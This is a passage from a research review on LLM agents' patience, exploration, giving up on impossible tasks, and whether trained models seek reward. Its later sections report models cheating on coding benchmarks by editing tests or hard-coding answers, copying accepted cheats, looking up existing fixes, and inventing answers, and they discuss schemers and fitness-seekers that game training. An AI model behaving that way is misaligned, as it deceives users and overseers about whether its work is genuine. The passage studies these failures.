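Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that produce its preference. In one method, activation patching, they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. Several methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, especially layer 24's attention component, which moves information between tokens.

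This localisation is loose, since the region covers about half of the model's 36 layers. The same region also carried unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far.

The researchers then tried to change the preference by steering. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated short-term from long-term answers, and added a multiple of it as the model ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise its probability from 50% to 77%. Steering in the opposite direction favoured short-term answers, and slightly stronger steering in either direction made the model's writing worse.

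Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the steering evidence suggestive. It indicates that the internal representation of time that observers can detect in the model also affects its answers. The experiment covered one small model and mostly financial choices. It didn't test whether steering a model towards the long term would also make it work longer at a task with a delayed reward.

### Waiting minute by minute

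To get a later reward, an agent usually has to keep choosing to wait, and one lapse can end the attempt. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tested this with a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for a larger reward. At each of 20 simulated minutes, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had to say whether it was waiting or eating the marshmallow. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, and waiting until the end earned 2. With no other way to earn points, an agent should wait if its discount factor is above about 0.964 per minute.

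Across 19,200 runs of the marshmallow test, 75.9% of agents waited to the end, about 12.5% ate at the first opportunity, and 11.6% ate later. After the first decision, the chance of eating averaged only about 0.7% per minute, but 13% of the remaining agents still ate before the end. Asking agents just once to choose between one marshmallow now and two later would miss these later failures.

Most of the variation came from the roles that the researchers assigned. Prompts could tell an agent that it was a child, an adult or a senior, and how much it craved sweets. The researchers also varied whether agents could see what others had done, and whether they had to question themselves before answering or merely could. They reported the effects as odds ratios for eating in any given minute:

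| Comparison | Odds ratio for eating |
|---|---|
| Child rather than adult | 66.3 |
| Senior rather than adult | 7.55 |
| Neutral about sweets rather than craving them | 0.03 |
| Required rather than optional self-questioning | 1.42 |
| Isolated rather than able to see other agents | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 66 would raise a 0.1% chance of eating in one minute to about 6%. Making self-questioning compulsory and letting agents see other agents both had small effects overall. About 74% of agents waited to the end when self-questioning was compulsory, compared with 78% when it was optional. Seeing other agents changed the share who waited by about one percentage point.

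When the researchers removed both the age and the craving, almost every agent waited. A model that eats the marshmallow after being told that it is a child who craves sweets is playing its role well. The experiment is good evidence that a persona can make a model give up a higher reward, but it gives little reason to think that this model is impatient without a persona. The paper's median eating time of 14.8 minutes can't be right, because three quarters of the agents never ate. That figure is probably the average time before an agent ate or the run ended.

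### Gambles with stated odds

Tak and colleagues tested how models handle uncertain rewards by having them choose between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where its average payout exceeded the sure amount. Without written reasoning, models' choices often barely depended on the average payout.

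The models behaved differently when they didn't know the odds. They could draw from an urn in which half the balls were winners, or from one with an unknown mixture and the same prize. Most models almost always chose the known urn, though they had no reason to expect the other to give a lower chance of winning. Choosing the known urn does no harm in a single draw, but in a repeated task, an agent that avoids unknown odds may never find a better source of reward.

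Prompts could change risk-taking as strongly as they changed waiting for later rewards. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, regardless of the average payoff.

### Odds learned from experience

In a bandit task, the model has to learn the odds by trying the options. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 to search for gold on two planets, X and Y. The prompt listed the results of every earlier trip. They ran each condition 200 times, with 100 trials per run, and limited each answer to one token so the models couldn't write out any reasoning.

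In the symmetric version, both planets gave a reward on 25% of trips. The models almost always tried planet X first and usually settled on one planet. With sampling temperature at zero, they chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, depending on the model. After a trip with no reward, the models switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

Averages across runs hid much of this. In one condition, DeepSeek chose X and Y exactly equally often on average, mostly because some runs stuck to X and others to Y.

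Wang and colleagues treat an even split of trips between the two planets as the benchmark for an unbiased learner. But when both planets give rewards equally often, any split yields about 25 rewards per 100 trips, which is what the models earned. Settling on one planet early would be a mistake if the odds might change or if the model had sampled too little to know that they were equal.

In the asymmetric version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. At temperature zero, the models chose X on 95% to 98% of trips. Their totals were typically 73 or 74, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. A simple learner that picks at random on 10% of trips would eventually average about 72.5 per 100 trips. The models rarely rechecked Y, but in this version rechecking would mostly have lowered their score.

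The experiment made success easier because the better planet was also the one the models nearly always tried first. It doesn't show how often they would have got stuck if Y had been better. Making Y the better planet in half of the runs would have tested this.

### What sampling temperature changes

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of token is. Raising it doesn't necessarily produce much exploration. If a model gives X a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, it still chooses X about 97% of the time at temperature 2.

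In the asymmetric task, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 remained rigid at every setting, but at temperature 2 Gemini 2.5 chose the better planet only 65% of the time, and its total rewards fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid. The poorer choices would account for a loss of about 16 rewards, so invalid answers can explain only a small part of the fall.

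Sampling a model at high temperature is a poor substitute for deliberate exploration. A good explorer tests the less familiar option only while there is still something to learn, whereas the model keeps making random choices after the evidence is clear.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model to the choices. They concluded that the language models updated their estimates slowly and almost always chose the option with the higher estimate. The second conclusion is doubtful because the setting that controls how closely choices follow the estimates was almost always at its maximum of 5. If one planet's estimated payoff were 0.25 and the other's were zero, the fitted model at that setting would choose the better planet only 78% of the time, far less consistently than the language models stuck to their choices. A habit of repeating the previous answer could produce the same behaviour,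 and the researchers suggest including such a habit in future models.

### Do newer models explore more?

Fish and colleagues found signs that newer models explore more. In one of their tasks, a model had up to 100 rounds to find the best set of products to buy within a budget, without knowing how good each product was. The researchers measured exploration by how many of the model's proposals were new. On the harder versions, o3-mini explored less than o4-mini, which explored less than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

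More exploration did not clearly lead to higher scores, since a model also has to use what it finds. In a separate pricing task where demand kept changing, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely followed the best price in 10 of 12 easy cases, while GPT-5 adapted much less well. These models could write notes and reason between rounds, unlike the models in the bandit experiment. The difference in exploration may come partly from the test format, so the single-token results don't establish a general limit on language models.

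Reinforcement learning can also change how a model explores. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) describes three common failures: models settle too early on the best option they have seen, repeat options that appear often in the history, and fail to act on their own correct reasoning. In bandit tasks and noughts and crosses, fine-tuning models with reinforcement learning on reasoning they had written themselves increased exploration and made their actions match their correct reasoning more often. Early fixation is therefore at least partly a product of training, and further training can reduce it.

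### Would these models match on baited sources?

None of these experiments used baited sources, so they can't show whether language models follow the matching law. The bandit task had fixed odds, so choosing only the better planet earns the most and also trivially satisfies the matching law.

Baited sources would show much more clearly how much reward a model loses by not rechecking. In the earlier example, where the two sources fill with probabilities of 30% and 10% per trial, a model as rigid as those in the asymmetric bandit task would lose about 18% of the available reward.

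A prompt that lists every earlier choice also shows when the model last visited each source, so the model could time its visits. An experimenter could check for this by looking at the order of the model's choices.

### Does a stated choice predict spent effort?

A language model that chooses $1,000 now over $2,000 later loses nothing, because it receives neither sum. *Sparks of Rationality* reports a reasoning trace in which Qwen3-4B was asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. The model wrote that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30. Its final answer followed the obvious pattern for questions about money rather than its written reasoning.

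A model might give a human-like answer because its training text contains many human choices, or because it is trying to serve the user. GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve is consistent with the first explanation, and the moderate interest rates in *EconEvals* are consistent with the second. Researchers could separate both explanations from a general preference about time by offering game points or computing time instead of money, and varying who receives them.

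Some evidence suggests that models' stated preferences carry over to their other answers. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting, like stating a preference, doesn't use up a limited budget of steps.

The results in *EconEvals* allow a rough comparison with behaviour over many rounds. In the money questions, o4-mini was more patient than Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with an implied rate of 3.9% against 11.3%. But o4-mini explored less in the purchasing task, even though exploring also takes patience, since a model gives up a familiar plan for information that may help later. A model's answers about money are therefore not a safe guide to how it will explore. The two kinds of patience may still be related, because exploration also depends on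 skill and on how a model reads its instructions.

A direct test would give an agent 100 tool calls to divide between two jobs. The quick job would earn 1 point per call, and the slow job would earn 5 points after four uninterrupted calls. The experimenter would first ask the agent which job it would choose, and then let it work. If the agent said the slow job was better but kept leaving it after two calls, its stated choice would not match how it used its calls. To find out whether the agent had just lost track of its progress, the experimenter could repeat the test with a counter showing how many calls remained before the reward.

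## What do language-model agents do when a task cannot be completed?

An agent that can't complete a task can stop and say so, keep trying, or get the score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Suppose a coding agent has to summarise a file but lacks the password for the server that holds it. It can report the missing password, keep requesting the file, or make up a plausible summary. If the grader only checks that a summary exists, the invented one scores 1 and the other two responses score 0. This score doesn't reflect that stopping to report the problem saves tokens and lets the user know what went wrong.

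### Noticing that a tool is missing

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents notice that they lack the means to do a task. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 first attempted 2,327 tasks from four benchmarks. For tasks that all three solved, the researchers removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

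The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to answer STOP if a necessary tool was missing. The false-continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which a model did not stop. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | False-continue rate | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it went on and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
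| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Under the Bayesian giving-up rule described earlier, an agent that knows a necessary tool is missing shouldn't try the task. GPT-5.5 did best, but still went ahead with almost a quarter of the impossible tasks. Going ahead used over four times as many tokens as stopping, so those tasks accounted for roughly 60% of the tokens it used on impossible tasks.

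The false continuation rate counts every run without a STOP, so a false continuation isn't always persistence. Cheng and colleagues looked at 100 runs that they had classed as correct completions despite the missing tools, and found that in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any required tool. They suggest that models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. But their published count of correct completions equals the number of false continuations for every model on every benchmark, so it probably includes wrong answers too. Some models may have made up an answer, as in the example of the invented summary.

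Qwen3.5-122B had a false-continue rate of 57.8% when it worked alone, but 2.6% when it only planned the task and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. A planner has to list what the task requires before either model calls a tool, which makes a missing tool easier to spot. Changing the planner affected the rate much more than changing the model that carried out the plan. These results suggest that Qwen3.5-122B could recognise most missing tools but often didn't check for them.

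Written reasoning lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest, which sometimes suggested outside services instead of stopping.

An agent that always stopped would have a false-continue rate of 0%, so a low rate could mean that an agent judges feasibility well or just that it stops often. A fair test also has to count the tasks that can be completed but that the agent abandons.

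### Recognising that no plan exists

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of error. They wrote 50 planning puzzles in ordinary language, ten of which had no solution. They made one delivery puzzle unsolvable by removing the only truck in the destination city. A hidden formal model of each puzzle determined which actions were legal and whether any plan could work.

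Four models attempted every puzzle with nine prompting methods or agent designs, and all of them could declare a puzzle unsolvable. They did so in only 32 of 360 episodes on unsolvable puzzles (8.9%). They wrongly gave up in 1 of 1,440 episodes on solvable ones.

When a model declared a puzzle unsolvable, it was right 32 times out of 33. When it made no such declaration, the puzzle was still unsolvable 19% of the time, barely less than the 20% among all puzzles, so a user would have learned almost nothing from the absence of a warning. The correct declarations were also concentrated on a few puzzles. Of the 22 made by models that planned without acting, 13 were about the same puzzle.

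The study is a better measure of whether agents recognise unsolvable puzzles than of how long they keep trying. When agents acted step by step, an illegal action ended the episode, so they could not continue after making one. About nine in ten of the unsolvable puzzles they failed to recognise ended this way.

The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training in long reasoning because the prompting methods they tested were designed for such models. The results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

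### More effort on the same task

Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they compute before and between actions. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings in eight models. The models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but failed some they had solved at lower effort. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, where it solved five it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved.

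This doesn't establish that extra effort made the model worse. If each of the 13 changed results had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting. When they ran another set of tasks four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would predict. They therefore treat the lost tasks as observations about single runs, which are what a user normally gets.

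The evidence of wasted effort is stronger. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. Across all models and benchmarks, the largest cost increase on tasks solved at every setting was 42-fold. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. On easy terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

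Higher effort also led the model to look up existing answers more often, which accounted for part of the apparent benefit of effort. In one software benchmark, the project's history contained the fix that people had originally written. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

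Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only if an external check fails. On the terminal tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and lowered its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. Some of the gain probably comes from having a second attempt. On an impossible task, the first attempt always fails an accurate check, so the method runs both attempts, saves no money, and still needs a rule for when to give up.

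Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, propose a similar approach to reading files. They measure waste as

(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost

so an agent that uses five times the necessary effort scores 4. Their method estimates which files a task needs, tries the smallest plausible change, and reads more only if a check fails. In a simulator with 121 edits, it succeeded every time and cost 85% less than a policy that gathered as much context as possible first. It cost 16% less than a stronger policy that adapted how much it retrieved. The researchers wrote these policies themselves, so the simulation shows how much effort agents could save and doesn't measure how much real agents waste. In a smaller test on a real codebase, GPT-4o also read more than it needed to, but the excess was milder.

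### Runs that don't stop and runs that stop early

Users report that agents sometimes persist too long and sometimes stop too early. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to identify 6,623 reported cases of an agent handling a task in an unwanted way. In 15.4% of these cases, the agent kept going without making progress, in 9.1% it used far more resources than the task warranted, and in 4.5% it stopped before the work was finished.

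Reports of agents running on were therefore more than three times as common as reports of agents stopping early, but the behaviour itself may not have been. People may be more likely to post about an agent that runs up a large bill than about one that quits. When the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the number who had experienced each kind of failure had almost no relation to how often it appeared on Reddit. The posts also don't show which tasks were impossible, so an agent that ran on may have been stuck on a task it could have completed another way.

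### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models get a passing score on coding tasks by an unintended route. A coding task normally consists of a written specification and a set of tests. *ImpossibleBench* uses a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the specification. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as that 7 is not prime. In the conflicting version, two tests expect different answers to the same question.

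Any program that follows the specification fails these tests. Models were told to prioritize the specification over the tests, so any pass counted as cheating. Models cheated by changing the tests or writing code that handled them as special cases.

The benchmark contains 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software, each in both versions. On the one-off software repairs, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 48% and o3 on 39%. GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Models had tools for the software repairs but lacked them for the short problems in the standard setup, so several differences could explain this gap.

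The researchers checked that each changed software task failed both with the original human fix and with no fix. This check misses some errors because a test file that can't run also fails in both cases. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a later team excluded 54 of 348 one-off repairs and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the changed test files were broken. A model might fail such a task whatever its intentions, or pass by repairing the file, so the errors could have raised or lowered the published rates.

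### Instructions and a way out

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. The loosest prompt told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor the code to the tests. The table shows how often models cheated on the conflicting version under different conditions:

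| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems: strictest prompt instead of loosest | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Software repairs: strict prompt instead of looser one | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Software repairs: option to end the run added | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| | o3 | 49% | 12% |

GPT-5 and o3 both still cheated on more than 85% of the short problems when a second prompt left out the demand to pass all the tests, so that demand was not the main cause of the cheating.

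The last two rows show what happened when models could submit a request for human help that immediately ended the run. GPT-5 already had instructions to stop if a test was wrong, but in the standard setup the run continued and the model kept receiving messages that its work had failed. The new option let it act on those instructions. Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less with the same option, so the option isn't enough for every model.

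Repeated feedback had a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repairs from 33% to 38%. It also raised success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, so removing feedback would make agents slightly less useful.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models still cheat on these tasks, but the rates vary widely. On the short problems, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models typically cheated early, after streaks of failed tests no longer than those in other attempts at the same point. This counts against the idea that models cheat only as a last resort.

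Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used similar problems but let agents report the faulty test. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of runs. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 runs, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The rule against cheating applied throughout. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs, even though it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

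Models from more than one company cheat, and they do so on other tasks as well as coding. *CheatBench* (2026), which also covers mathematical research, office work and visual tasks, reports that current leading models are highly prone to cheating.

### Does impossibility cause the cheating?

Models also take shortcuts when an honest solution is available. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents worked on machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut. The share of solutions that judges classed as exploiting a flaw in the task ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was only 16.3% on a classification task whose data contained no signal to learn from, but that task also offered a different kind of shortcut. Telling agents to produce valid results lowered the overall rate by about 6 percentage points, far less than the strictest prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating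 on the short problems.

Studies disagree about whether harder tasks lead to more cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that shortcut attempts were more common on tasks at the edge of what the models could solve. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier.

The two studies count different things, which may explain the disagreement. ImpossibleBench counts only cheats that pass, and a model usually has to satisfy many sound tests as well as the faulty one. A model that can't do most of a hard task will fail even if it tries to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* counts attempts, including failed ones. Difficulty may therefore make models try to cheat more often but succeed less often.

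### Why don't they stop?

Models in the missing-tool and planning studies probably failed to stop in large part because they judged feasibility poorly. Lack of permission can't fully explain these failures, since the models in both studies had explicit instructions on how to stop. The models in the planning study also showed no general readiness to give up, as they almost never abandoned a solvable puzzle. The planner result suggests that some models could judge feasibility much better if their role required them to check it first.

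Ignorance of the fault explains the cheating less well. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the run, so it must have been able to recognise many of the faulty tests. Telling a model about the fault also doesn't always help much. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, sometimes with a note saying that the test was faulty. The note reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a course experiment, *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, agents often wrote that they were acting dishonestly to avoid failure.

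Instructions affect cheating, but agents can cheat without being explicitly told to persist. GPT-5 and o3 cheated at high rates without being told they had to pass the tests, and Claude Opus 4.1 still cheated when given strict instructions and an option to stop. Low effort also doesn't explain the shortcuts well, because GPT-5.6 Sol looked for existing answers much more often at higher effort.

Training that never rewards stopping could produce all three failures: missed impossibility, wasted effort and cheating. Suppose a pass scores 1 point and everything else scores 0. Any attempt with some chance of passing then beats an honest report, however likely the task is to be impossible. Now suppose the grader gives 0.3 points for a correct report that a task is impossible, and the agent would pass half of the possible tasks. If q is the agent's estimate of the chance that the task is impossible,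 a report is worth more when

0.3q > 0.5(1 − q)

which means that q has to be above 62.5%. The agent would have a reason to stop, but a cheat that scores 1 would still earn more than a report, so the grader would also have to catch cheats.

This account fits the lopsided errors in the planning study and the earlier finding that tasks on which every attempt scores zero don't teach a model to stop. But none of these experiments changed how a model was trained, so they can't confirm the account or rule it out. The missing-tool study offers some indirect support. False continuations were less common in larger Qwen models, but more common in Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Size alone therefore can't explain them, and differences in training are a plausible cause.

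Vaid's results on acceptance bear most directly on whether models pursue the score. With the sentence about acceptance, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of cheating rose from 6% to 44%, although the sentence contained no information about how to cheat or whether a test was faulty, and the rule against cheating still applied. New knowledge therefore can't explain the increase. The model may have wanted its work accepted, or it may have read the sentence as permission to cheat, which is the explanation Vaid favours.

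Trying to get work accepted also can't explain all the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. A rejected cheat gives an agent little reason to expect acceptance, but it contains code that passes the faulty test.

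## Do trained agents pursue reward itself or the things that were rewarded?

A model that writes special code to pass a faulty test may be trying to get a high score, or it may be repeating a kind of answer that scored well in training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that researchers had been too quick to assume that trained agents pursue reward.

### What the update does with reward

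Turner's argument starts from how training changes an agent. Algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO adjust the policy's parameters after each action by roughly

change = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the update for language models in the same way, with a whole response as the action. The reward only scales the update. The formula doesn't require the agent to observe the reward, think about it or want it.

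Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever makes the AI recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to press the button again, and its training has given it no reason to care about that.

Turner concluded that deep reinforcement learning won't usually produce a reward optimiser, which he defined as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. He accepted that agents might come to value reward weakly, alongside other things.

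Many researchers had written as if trained agents pursue reward itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the field's classic textbook, which describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". The paper also examines the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a total of numerical rewards can express any goal. The hypothesis holds only if preferences meet five conditions, one of which is that any two outcomes can be compared. Even then, it implies only that a designer can write down a reward for a given goal, not that an agent trained on that reward will have the goal or want the reward.

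Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this to the weaker claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The original claim was too strong because an update can also strengthen parts of the network that played no role in the action. For example, a connection with a weight of zero contributes nothing to a choice, but the update can still change it if its input was active at the time. If an agent's network represents "this will be rewarded" while the agent picks up rubbish for other reasons, training could therefore link that representation to the action. Turner acknowledged this route to reward-seeking but considered it only one of many directions training could take.

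### Why predicting the grader might win

In the discussion below Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward. An agent that understands its situation well will tend to earn more by doing whatever it expects the grader to reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour doing that. Trying to complete the task earns as much only if the grader never makes a mistake.

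Lukas Finnveden added that even small grading mistakes can favour predicting the grader if they are always present. Suppose a grader wrongly fails good work on 5% of tasks, and a model makes half its attempts by doing what the user wants and half by predicting what the grader will accept. With groups of eight attempts, GRPO gives no signal on the other 95% of tasks, because all eight attempts pass. On the misgraded 5%, the four attempts that predicted the grader get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, so every update favours predicting the grader.

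But a model could also do what users want except in a learned list of cases, such as copying the expected output when a test looks faulty. If the grader keeps making the same few kinds of mistake, a model with such a list earns as much reward as one that predicts the grader. If new kinds of mistake keep appearing, the list will always be out of date. This objection is therefore weaker when the grader's mistakes are more varied.

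Steve Byrnes replied that other pressures in training could outweigh a small difference in reward. One is regularisation, which penalises some solutions regardless of how well they score. He also suggested that an agent that already cares about completing tasks and understands how training works might avoid actions that would teach it to care about reward instead. Language models have less opportunity to do this because engineers choose their training tasks.

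### Does reward hacking settle the question?

By 2025, researchers had caught many models cheating on coding tests, and some people took this as evidence against Turner's view. He replied in December 2025 that writing the expected answers into the code is an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification, and doesn't show that a model is trying to maximise the reward signal. He cited an experiment in which one of Anthropic's Claude models could change its own reward function and did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

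The disagreement is partly about what the agent would have to be aiming at. A user wants working software, so engineers write tests, and the grader turns the results into a score. A model that knowingly hard-codes answers isn't aiming at working software, but it could be aiming at passing the tests or at the score, or acting out of habit with no aim at all. Turner's reply defends his claim about the reward signal, but the user still has software that doesn't work.

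Turner also conceded that direct pursuit of reward was more likely than he had thought in 2022. The AI in his example learns to pick up rubbish before it has any concept of reward. A language model, however, is trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so some of its early reasoning may be about what will score well. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning.

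### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent may pursue neither the reward nor the thing its designers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent from 2022 that earned its reward by collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

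An observer who saw only the training levels could have thought the agent was pursuing the reward, the coin or the end of the level. Moving the coin ruled out the coin as its main goal. The agent was a small network trained from scratch, and it probably had no concept of reward. The example shows how easily observers can misidentify a goal, but it is weak evidence about whether today's language models seek reward.

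### Different motives can earn the same score

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalised this problem in December 2025 with what they call the behavioural selection model. The model treats an AI's possible motives as competing for influence over its behaviour. A motive gains influence in training if it leads to highly rewarded actions, whatever the motive is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published by an AI safety organisation in January 2026, summarises three broad kinds of motive that could do equally well:

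- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected by training.
- A schemer has a long-term goal of its own and earns reward so that developers will deploy it.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and agreeing with users, that together earn a high score.

If these motives all produce the same rewarded actions, we can't tell from those actions which one the agent has. Suppose someone thinks an agent is three times as likely to be a kludge as a fitness-seeker. If both would give the rewarded answer every time, the odds are still three to one after a million rewarded answers.

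So far, estimates of how likely trained agents are to pursue reward itself rest mostly on informal arguments. A single goal that applies to every task, such as getting reward, may be reinforced more than a drive that helps with only a few. A schemer, which seeks reward as a means to a long-term goal, also has to reason that reward will serve that goal. This extra step never improves its score, so it might fade during training. Neither argument justifies much confidence.

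The model also assumes that training selects motives effectively. Trained agents often miss the best policy even in simple tasks, so a real AI could have a motive that fits none of these optimal types. Mallen later clarified that the model omits the effect of an AI reflecting on its own motives, which he thinks might be the most important influence on them. He also expects AI systems to pass motives to one another, much as people do through culture, once they can work coherently for long enough.

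### Fitness-seekers that don't simply want reward

An agent could be a fitness-seeker without wanting a high score on its current episode. Redwood Research considers an agent that wants only the return that follows its current action. If reward comes only at the end of an episode and isn't discounted, every action in the episode has the same return, so this agent would behave like one that wants a high score for the episode. The two could behave differently if training scored each step separately, as Farquhar and colleagues' MONA method does.

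Another type, an influence-seeker, wants developers to deploy it and would give up reward for that. Redwood Research's proposed "honest test" could distinguish it from an agent that cares only about reward on the current episode. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own training on an isolated computer and see whether it gave itself the maximum reward. An influence-seeker should refuse, while the other agent should accept even if it expects the developers to discard it afterwards.

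A refusal therefore wouldn't show that the model was safe. The model might also refuse because it didn't believe the offer, and training it to refuse could simply teach it to distrust such offers.

It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do when it knows there is no grader. It might keep acting as if it were in training, in case it was, or its other motives might take over as it became more confident that training had ended. Redwood Research treats all these types as idealised and expects real motives to be mixed.

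### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, ran the most direct experiment on reward-seeking. They measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An agent that only repeats rewarded behaviour has no reason to act differently when those beliefs change.

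The researchers changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, because a model might imitate any behaviour it read about. They left this information out of the prompt because capable models may suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 was told that the grader and the users preferred different styles, recognised this as a test and chose the users' preferred style.

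There was another difficulty. If a model believes that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They trained one copy of the model on these beliefs and a second copy on the reverse, then calculated

gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the other party favours it

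A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they had trained that version less successfully, but the result is still a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size.

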